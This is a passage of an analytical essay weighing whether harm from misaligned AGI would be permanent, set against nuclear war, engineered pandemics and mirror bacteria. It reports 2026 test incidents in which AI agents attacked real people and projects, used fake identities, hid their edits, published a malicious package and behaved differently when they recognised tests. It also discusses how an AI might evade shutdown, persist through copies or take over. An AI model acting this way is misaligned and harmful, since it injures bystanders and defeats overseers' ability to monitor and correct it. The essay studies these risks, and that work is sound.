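Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that extinction from an engineered disease may be extremely unlikely, but that nobody can rule it out. One of their three estimates uses past terrorist attacks with biological and chemical weapons. In those attacks, a death toll ten times as high is about a third as likely. If that pattern held for attacks of any size, about 14 in a million would kill more than five billion people. They assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size would lead to extinction,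 which gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million.

This estimate assumes that a pattern found among much smaller attacks also holds for an attack that kills most of humanity, and the 10% is a guess. Their other two estimates come from an informal survey at a 2008 conference and from studies of laboratory accidents. When all three are expressed as a risk per century, the highest is 12,500 times the lowest, and Ord's estimate is higher than all of them. The numbers therefore add little to the conclusion they state in words.

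### Collapse without near-total lethality

A disease could bring down a civilisation without killing nearly everyone, if enough of the people who run essential services died or stopped work. Gopal and colleagues describe two ways this could happen, the first of which they call a "wildfire" pandemic.

1. A deadly and very contagious respiratory disease appears, perhaps in several places at once.
2. Most people stay at home, but those who supply food, water, power and law enforcement have to keep working.
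3. Many of these workers fall ill or die. Others refuse to work, because they are afraid of infecting their families.
4. Households run out of supplies and people go out to find them, which spreads the disease and disrupts services further.
5. Law and order breaks down, and society collapses.

The third step depends on what workers believe as well as the disease. If enough of them thought the danger was unacceptable, services could fail even while cases were falling.

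Gopal and colleagues define a wildfire pathogen as one that kills more than 20% of the people who become ill and spreads from each case to more than 5.5 others. In four thousand years of cities and trade, only smallpox has come close. If a disease with a 20% death rate infected everyone, it would kill 1.6 billion people. The researchers estimate that another three billion would starve if the workers who make and distribute fertiliser were lost. If none of these deaths overlapped, about 3.4 billion people would remain, more than three times as many as would survive the largest nuclear war in the famine model.

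The survivors would also have undamaged buildings and machines and a normal climate. Their position would be close to Rodriguez's mildest case, in which half of humanity dies. She considers extinction exceedingly unlikely in that case. A wildfire disease could be much deadlier than its definition requires, but even a 90% death rate would leave hundreds of millions of people alive unless the famine killed most of them too.

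Whether essential workers would stay at home is the hardest step to judge, and Gopal and colleagues treat it as an open question. Most essential workers kept working during COVID-19, but that is weak evidence about a disease many times as deadly. The scenario also assumes that governments have not prepared. Filtering the air someone breathes can reduce the risk of infection nearly 10,000-fold, and the researchers want essential workers to have comfortable equipment that supplies sterilised air, at a target price of about $200 each. Everyone else could then stay at home until they had equipment too, and each country could eliminate the disease within its borders.

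The other scenario is a "stealth" pandemic, in which a disease spreads quickly with few or no symptoms and causes severe illness or death years later. The researchers compare it to a fast-spreading version of HIV. Most of humanity could be infected before anyone noticed, so people would not take precautions out of fear and governments would have no reason to close their borders. If nobody found a treatment in time, most essential workers could become disabled or die within a few years of each other.

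No natural disease combines such rapid spread with such serious delayed harm. Gopal and colleagues suggest looking for such a disease by sequencing the genetic material in sewage, because anything that causes a pandemic must first become rapidly more common. This would provide a warning, though governments might hesitate to impose costly measures while nobody was ill. The delay would give researchers years to look for a treatment. Some people might also be resistant, as with other diseases.

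The third step of the proliferation argument, that the capability spreads to more and more people, fits biology better than nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas Gopal and colleagues expect that thousands of people could eventually cause a pandemic. If 1,000 groups each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a pandemic in any year, the chance of getting through a decade without one would be 37%. Threats of retaliation would do little to deter a group that wanted civilisation to end.

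### Island refuges

Islands are the clearest example of how isolation can limit a pandemic. In 1918 American Samoa kept influenza out with a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa admitted an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. During COVID-19, New Zealand prevented widespread infection until most of its adults had been vaccinated.

The public health researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 20 island states as possible refuges from an extreme pandemic by location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. New Zealand has about five million people. If a disease eventually got in and killed 98% of them, as disease did to the Western Abenaki, about 100,000 would survive. That is above Rodriguez's danger range, even if everyone elsewhere had died.

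A refuge that stayed free of the disease would be much more valuable than a place where some people survived it, because the refuge would also preserve universities, factories and a working government. Its main difficulties would be closing its borders in time and then managing without imports. In a stealth pandemic, it would probably close them too late. Someone determined to kill everyone could also try to bring the disease in. Refuges therefore make extinction much less likely after a pandemic that people notice early, but offer less protection against a disease designed to avoid notice.

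### Mirror bacteria

Isolation works best against a pathogen that can survive only in people, because it runs short of hosts as they die or become immune. A pathogen that can also live in other species, or in soil and water, can persist however few people remain. A fungus has driven some amphibians to extinction in roughly this way, because it infects many species and does not die out when one becomes rare.

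The most extreme example would be a mirror bacterium, a synthetic organism that nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned against creating them. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) argues that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so bacteria built from mirror-image molecules could escape much of that recognition. Ordinary bacteria often get through the skin, gut or lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until they killed the person. The same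 could happen in animals, and plants appear to have a similar weakness.

Viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking mirror bacteria. If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they might spread through soil and water like an invasive species, evolve, and infect people repeatedly. The scientists say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

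This would weaken each of the limits on an ordinary disease. Variation in immunity would help less if nobody's immune system worked well against the bacteria. Avoiding other people would not protect someone from contaminated soil, and animals could carry the bacteria to remote islands. Antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but Adamala and colleagues think nobody could use them widely enough to stop the bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems. Even viruses made to attack mirror bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm, according to the accompanying technical report, which Hanks quotes.

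Laboratory safeguards might not help for long. Scientists could make mirror bacteria dependent on a substance that does not occur in nature, but two of the warning's authors argue in Think Global Health that removing such a safeguard would be relatively easy once anyone had built one. They favour preventing anyone from building a mirror bacterium, because nobody could recall it once it was released.

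Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, when *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) discussed how to explain its dangers to the public. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, no research group is known to be trying to create it, and experts think it is still 10 to 30 years away. Scientists cannot yet make all the mirror-image parts of a cell, or assemble even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts.

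After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have refused to support work aimed at creating it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. ECOticias reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board says a catastrophic threat to humanity is possible in some scenarios, and calls for governments to agree on clear limits well before anyone can make such an organism.

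The science remains disputed. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is not strong. In some animal studies, short chains of mirror-image amino acids provoked strong immune responses. Perrin also argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. Antibiotics would help patients but could not protect whole ecosystems, so immunity matters more. If ordinary immune systems could control mirror bacteria, much of the case for worldwide disaster would fail.

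Experts were also divided at a September 2025 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). One speaker said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing, including how mirror organisms would compete with natural ones. Another said that natural barriers may limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel held at the World Health Organization, notes that much of the recent campaign about the risk has links to philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk. Those links might affect which dangers receive attention, but they are not evidence about how mirror bacteria would behave.

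Some researchers are working on ways to detect mirror life. Nield (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, that this may now be possible. Early detection could help contain a laboratory leak, but it would be much less useful once the bacteria had spread through soil and oceans.

### Whether AGI is the only such danger

For pathogens like those that already exist, the second claim is about as accurate as it was for nuclear weapons. It is false if taken literally, because nothing about how diseases spread guarantees that civilisation would recover from the worst of them. But a single pandemic would probably not cause permanent loss. It would have to overcome isolation, resistance and human precautions almost everywhere, or cause a collapse from which hundreds of millions of survivors never recovered.

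Mirror bacteria are a more serious counterexample. If the 2024 warning is right, the harm they could do has no obvious limit, and nobody could reverse their spread. Even so, the loss to civilisation might not be permanent. The bacteria might remain forever while people learned to live with them, using filtered air, treated water and protected farms. It is unclear whether enough people could do so while many of the plants and animals around them died.

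A defender of the irreversibility criterion could reply that the claim concerns earlier technologies, and mirror life does not exist yet. This defends the claim as worded but does not answer the reductio, which only requires a technology that could cause permanent loss and that most people would not want to control by threatening war. The reductio applies whether that technology arrives before or after AGI.

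So permanence does not set AGI apart from every other danger. Mirror bacteria may also cause permanent harm, and so might nuclear war and engineered pandemics in their worst forms. Anyone who thinks permanence alone justifies force against AGI developers should also accept force against a laboratory that is close to making a mirror bacterium and refuses to stop. Some people would accept that. So far, though, scientists have relied on persuasion and on funders' refusal to support the work, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct as a step towards government action. Scientists give up fairly little by not making mirror bacteria, because Adamala and colleagues see few benefits in them and think chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. Developers who gave up AGI would be giving up much more.

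## Why the harm from misaligned AGI might be permanent, and why it might not

The first of the four claims is that the worst harm from AGI would be permanent. Comparing AGI with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases is useful only if this claim is true. A misaligned AGI might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive but prevent them from ever regaining control. People could also lose control slowly by handing over one decision after another, even if no AI tried to take control. Each outcome needs its own explanation of why nobody could reverse it, and some of these explanations are much better than others.

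### Killing everyone

Extinction is permanent, so the question is whether an AGI could cause it. Yudkowsky's usual example, in the list MIRI published, involves nanotechnology. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins. They form a microscopic factory, which builds artificial bacteria that run on sunlight and air. The bacteria spread on the wind, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a much smarter system could do. Nobody has built anything like this factory or these bacteria, so the scenario's plausibility depends on how much new engineering an AI could get right with little trial and error.

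The American research institute RAND studied more familiar ways that AI might cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the project in the Scientific American essay *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would refute it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

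| Means | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads | People are too dispersed, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly, if an AI spread several that together killed nearly everyone they infected | Some communities would isolate themselves |
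| Heating the planet | Yes, with a few hundred million tonnes of gases much stronger than carbon dioxide | The AI would have to evade international monitoring |

The heating scenario is the most thorough, because it would leave no habitable place on Earth. The gas required weighs less than the plastic people make in a year, and it would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. But the emissions would be hard to hide. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues noticed an unexpected rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned industrial gas that also warms the planet. RAND's scenario would require more than ten thousand times that amount.

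The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed.

1. It would have to make extinction its objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep working after society collapsed, in order to kill the remaining survivors.

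The team thought an AI that lacked any one of these four capabilities would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. They judged that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but could not rule it out. They also thought someone might plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

Yudkowsky would dispute the first requirement, since in his argument people die merely because they are in the way. But an AI whose only aim was to stop people from interfering would have little reason to hunt down the last few thousand. These survivors would die only if it also took the land, air or sunlight they needed. Extinction is therefore more likely if the AI has an open-ended goal, such as making as much of something as possible.

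At present, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, because people mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power lines it depends on. A system that planned ahead would wait until robots could do this work. That would give people more time, but the AI's good behaviour in the meantime would be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards.

### An opponent that can try again

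Unlike soot and viruses, an AGI could react to what survivors do. This is the best reason to think its harm might be permanent when theirs would not be.

Rodriguez's case against extinction after a collapse depends on survivors living in many separate groups, so that what kills one group may spare another. Suppose there are 800 groups, and each has a 50% chance of surviving an attack. A single attack has practically no chance of killing them all. But if the attacker keeps attacking the remaining groups, the chance that nobody is left is about 46% after ten attacks and 98% after fifteen. The calculation assumes that survivors never learn to hide better or form new groups, and that the attacker gains nothing from experience.

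An opponent could also prevent recovery without killing anyone. After a nuclear war, the survivors' chance of rebuilding would depend on things like how much coal and how many books were left. If an AI destroyed every power station that people built, they would have almost no chance of rebuilding, however much coal and knowledge they had.

All of RAND's scenarios use weapons or chemicals that people could make without AGI. If an AGI released engineered diseases, the diseases would kill people, and the AGI would contribute planning and persistence. So the important distinction is between kinds of agent, not between AGI and earlier technologies. A pandemic is more dangerous if an AI or a person is working to make sure that nobody survives it.

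A critic can therefore replace the AGI with a human group that wants to end civilisation and repeat the reductio. The defender's best answer is that no human group could keep going long enough to succeed. Its members would need food from the society they were destroying, they could catch the disease they had released, and any of them might have second thoughts. An AGI that no longer needed people would have none of these weaknesses. This is a good answer, but it depends on the AGI's ability to survive without people, which is the fourth of RAND's requirements.

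If an AGI had to use older weapons, controls on those weapons would also protect people from AGI. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would protect people no matter who the attacker was, but they would do nothing against a weapon that nobody had thought of.

### Losing control without dying

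Critics of RAND's study replied that an AI would not have to kill everyone to win. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI could likewise seize power by showing that resistance was hopeless, or by deceiving people so that few resisted. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. The critics also objected that RAND had no good reason to assume an AI would use only three methods.

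This reply greatly lowers the number of deaths needed for a permanent loss, but it does not show that the loss would be permanent. The Dutch regained their country five years later, when Allied armies defeated Germany. But if an AI controlled the whole world, no outside army could come, so people would have to free themselves or wait for the AI to fail.

Turning off an AI might be difficult because software is easy to copy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes the fear that a rogue system could evade oversight, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. If people had a 99% chance of finding each copy, they would have a 37% chance of finding all of 100 copies, and about a 0.004% chance of finding all of 1,000. But a copy can't do anything until it runs on suitable chips, and the most capable models need a lot of them. Governments might be able to stop the AI by cutting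 the power to every large data centre, even if they couldn't find every copy. That would be enormously expensive, and harder if AI had already spread to smaller machines or if hospitals and power grids depended on it.

Copying also affects how long an AI could stay in control. An AI with a constant one-in-1,000 chance of losing control each year would have a 37% chance of keeping it for a thousand years, but less than a 0.01% chance of keeping it for ten thousand. With any constant risk of this size, its subjects would eventually go free if they were still alive. Now suppose the AI ran copies at ten sites, each with an independent 10% chance of failing in any year, and the surviving sites always repaired the others. The chance of all ten failing in the same year would be one in ten billion. Over the billion years that Earth may remain habitable, the chance of total failure would be about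 10%.

However, identical copies share the same flaws, so their failures are not independent. If a shared flaw had even a 0.01% chance of disabling every site in a given year, the AI would last about 10,000 years on average. That would be horrifying to live through, but it is short compared with a billion years, and civilisation might recover afterwards. The loss would be permanent only if the AI kept finding and removing flaws in itself, or if people died out before it failed.

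Human rulers could use AI in the same way. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the country lost a war, or soldiers and officials stopped obeying. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because officers refused to attack the Russian parliament. A ruler with AI soldiers, police and administrators would not need people to obey. The ruler would still die, but could leave behind an AI that would not age or stop following instructions to preserve the regime.

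An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with its makers' intentions, so any harm it did would not depend on misalignment. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, lists malicious uses of AI separately from "an irreversible loss of human control". Either could cause permanent harm, but only the loss of control supports the claim that misaligned AGI differs from earlier dangerous technologies.

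### Slow loss of control

In all the cases so far, someone or something takes power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual view "decisive" because it involves an abrupt event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms build up to such an outcome.

1. AI systems cause harms that are serious but not existential. They spread false information, help criminals attack computer networks, put people out of work and make mass surveillance cheap.
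2. These harms make one another worse. People who have lost their jobs and distrust the news may also stop trusting elections, for example.
3. Governments, markets and other institutions become less able to absorb shocks.
4. A shock that they would once have survived causes failures that spread from one to the next.
5. Civilisation collapses and does not recover.

The first four steps are plausible, and they resemble the cascading failures that Ritchie expects from a limited nuclear war. The last step is much less certain. Weak institutions could explain a deeper collapse, but not why people would never rebuild. The survivors might include most of the world's population, and they would have a normal climate and working machines, so they would be better placed to recover than the survivors of a nuclear war. They would probably recover if nothing kept suppressing them.

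*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, proposes something that might keep people powerless. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives people some power over them. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer need people and could gradually stop serving them. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rivals. No AI would have to plan a takeover, and there might be no collapse, since the economy could keep growing while people lost any say in it.

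Kulveit and colleagues' account explains permanence better than a collapse scenario does, because people would also lose the means of reversing the change. Strikes, for example, would not work if nobody needed the strikers. Some states that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend little on their citizens' taxes and often allow them little influence. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that people who set up strong protections while they still have power may be able to keep them.

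An expert essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) predicts that AI could disempower people either quickly, through a rogue system, or gradually. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) provides some evidence of growing dependence, finding that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States and that its adoption is outpacing the safeguards. But people can depend on a technology without losing control of it. Modern cities depend completely on electricity, for example, and people still decide how to use it.

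A slow loss also fits poorly with definitions that require a single event. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment at which humanity failed. Suppose a series of changes each removes 5% of the future's remaining expected value. No one change would come close to being an existential catastrophe, but after 14 of them more than half the value would be gone. But a slow loss also gives people more chances to change course than a sudden takeover would.

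### Whether smaller failures will come first

If serious AI failures start small, developers can learn from them, and AGI looks more like aviation. One such failure occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its researchers asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated computer network. They gave the models internet access to download tools, and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

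In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

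Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same task, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. This was far from self-replication, but the first agent's actions still had effects after its run ended.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found that some prompts had wrongly led agents to think they could not solve the task within the rules, and that nobody had been monitoring the runs live. It began restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was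 attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

U.S. senators also heard about the failure in September, when Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, testified at a hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Within three months of the incident, researchers had contained it, reproduced it and published what they learned. Nobody died, but the response was otherwise much like the one that follows an air crash.

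The details of the incident are less reassuring. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Noticing an attack after three days is good enough only if people can still repair the damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

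Other failures did cause harm. Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests that should not have had internet access. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, an older model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. These harms were serious for the victims, but they were bounded and did not damage civilisation as a whole.

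Anthropic's investigation also shows how people can miss a failure or learn the wrong lesson from it. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set containing one of the four incidents. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

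In one simulated test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models also attacked less often in AISI's replays, but more often stated that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests, and that part would not carry over to real situations.

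### Whether the lessons would carry over

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn all sorts of things from systems too weak to kill them, but he doubts they will learn what they need to, for roughly these reasons.

1. Developers can safely train and test a misaligned system only while it is too weak to do fatal damage.
2. A system that could defeat its makers has options that weaker systems never had.
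3. Some faults will therefore first appear in a system that is already dangerous, and others may return after developers seem to have fixed them.
4. If capabilities improve quickly, many of these faults may appear at about the same time.

His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have descendants, and for most of human history their desires led them to do so. Then technology advanced very fast by evolutionary standards, and people used contraception to satisfy the same desires without having children. Someone observing humans 40,000 years ago would have had little warning of this. But this is only one precedent, and natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can inspect a model, try to provoke the faults they expect, and change its training.

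A made-up example shows how much the chance of survival depends on when faults appear. Suppose an AGI would have 20 faults, each with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. If developers fixed none of them, the chance of survival would be about 12%. Now suppose developers fix 90% of the faults that appear earlier, in weaker systems. If all 20 appeared early, 2 would remain, and the chance of survival would be 81%. If only 10 appeared early, 11 would remain, and the chance would be about 31%.

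Yudkowsky's example of a late fault is a system that behaves well to deceive its developers. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that related problems appear early. Mythos 5 deceived strangers and hid what it had done while far too weak to threaten humanity, and researchers could study how it did so. But deceiving outsiders to complete a task is different from hiding its aims from its developers until it could overpower them, and no test of a weak model can include a real opportunity to take over the world.

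These failures may also have been small because the models had limited capabilities, which is worrying. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

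The 2026 International AI Safety Report reached a similar conclusion about capability. According to Axios's summary, the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, and would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out early in the year, before AISI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in which models made some progress on hiding their actions and gaining access to real-world systems. Neither assessment is a reason to expect that a more capable misaligned system would also be harmless.

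How much time developers have to learn depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report contrary evidence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, because they take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. If that happened quickly, developers might have only a few weeks to apply a lesson that now takes them three months to learn.

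### Whether society could absorb the failures

Kapoor and colleagues argue that alignment is only one of the defences people need, and that the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and limiting their spread will be enough. They also expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which would leave more time to adapt.

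AISI's incident supports them in a small way, because ordinary precautions against human criminals worked against a misaligned model. The maintainer who refused the malicious code did not need to know whether an AI had written it or what its goals were, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

The essay in Imagining the Digital Future objects that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Resilience can't help after extinction, but it could make extinction less likely. Suppose a takeover requires five separate steps. If an AI has an 80% chance of completing each, it has about a 33% chance of completing all five. If better security lowers the chance to 50% per step, the chance of completing all five falls to about 3%. An AI that could make ten independent attempts would still have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, so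 people would also have to notice the failed attempts and respond. The precautions might not apply to any of the steps if the AI could design a weapon nobody had foreseen.

Resilience would probably help most against slow loss of control. While voters and companies still had influence, they could make sure that people kept the ability to run essential services without AI and kept the legal power to remove it. These measures would not stop a superintelligent opponent, but the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not involve one.

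### How often a failure would be permanent

The first of the four claims, that the harm from AGI could be permanent, is plausible. An opponent that planned, repaired itself and no longer needed people could prevent recovery in a way that soot and viruses cannot. But this claim is about the worst case, and it does not imply that most, or even many, AGI failures would be permanent.

Even if nearly every AI failure were recoverable, AI could still be very dangerous if it failed often enough, because each failure would carry some risk of permanent harm. Repeated nuclear wars could be very dangerous for the same reason.

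Yudkowsky's first premise goes further than the first claim, because it holds that operating a misaligned AGI at a dangerous level of capability kills everyone. This difference greatly affects the earlier illustration of proliferation, in which five developers each had a 5% chance of a fatal failure every year and the chance of surviving ten years was about 8%. If only one failure in fifty is fatal, the chance of survival rises to about 95%, and the developers would on average have two or three failures to learn from. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle which figure is closer to the truth, because none of the models involved could have ended civilisation.

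## Whether permanent harm can be recognised in advance

Anyone who bases a policy on the irreversibility criterion has to predict whether a technology could cause a permanent catastrophe, because it would be too late to decide after one had happened. They may fear a harm that could never happen or miss one that could. Scientists have had to make such predictions several times since 1942, and should be judged by what they could have concluded from what they knew at the time.

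### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists in Berkeley, California, were studying how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Hans Bethe, another of the group, explained the worry in an interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into carbon and oxygen, and release energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough to repeat the reaction, the fire would spread around the world.

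Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", and thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

Whether such a fire spreads depends on the ratio between the energy that hot electrons radiate away and the energy that reactions release in each new layer of air. If the losses are greater than the gains, the layer cools and the fire goes out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked out this ratio in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a dangerous value. The losses were still always greater, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. But they recommended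 more work, because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood ruled out the danger for the oceans as well as the air. Even if seawater contained twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it does, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Compton apparently kept worrying. According to a 1959 interview, he had thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, and had approved the first test after calculating the odds of igniting the atmosphere at slightly less than one in three million. Other accounts give three in a million. Bethe replied that the interviewer had completely misunderstood Compton, and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. If the odds had been one in three million, the expected loss from the test would have been about 770 lives counting only the 2.3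 billion people then alive, or more than three billion counting Bostrom's 10^16 possible future lives.

This is the best case for the criterion, because the physicists could describe exactly how the harm would happen and they checked it before the test. But they were extrapolating. Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the first test had carried greater risks than a hydrogen bomb would, because the conclusions about the first test had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

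### Changing reasons to fear extinction by nuclear war

The United States later miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb, which it tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in March 1954. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

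Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others cited the fishermen in July 1955, in an appeal now known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", mainly because of fallout. Nobody knew how far the dust could spread, and they feared that most people would die slowly from it.

In 1948 Russell was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with a war he expected the West to win. By 1955 both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he was asking all governments to renounce war. He saw the possibility of permanent loss as a reason not to use force, since force could start the war he feared.

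The American journalist Jonathan Schell made the argument at greater length in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). By then the main worry was the ozone layer. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that a large nuclear war could destroy 30–70% of the ozone over the northern hemisphere, exposing crops, animals and people to much more ultraviolet light.

1. The effects of a full-scale war would interact in ways that nobody can predict, and nobody can run the experiment.
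2. Extinction is therefore possible, though not certain.
3. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so no gain could make up for it.
4. So people have no right to take the chance, even if it is small.

Schell defended the last step by writing that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Like the Kelly argument, this is too strict if taken literally.

Soot from burning cities is now the main reason to fear a worldwide famine after a nuclear war, but neither Russell nor Schell relied on it. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues published the first climate models of nuclear winter in December 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a more detailed model and judged the apocalyptic version of the theory very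 improbable.

Explanations of how nuclear war could cause human extinction changed repeatedly. In 1946 many people called the bomb a threat to human existence, but they could not describe how a war would kill people far from the explosions. The proposed cause was fallout in 1955, ozone loss in 1982 and soot in 1983, and by 1986 extinction seemed unlikely again. During those decades governments built tens of thousands of warheads. If the more pessimistic climate models are right, these arsenals could have starved most of humanity long before anyone had identified the danger.

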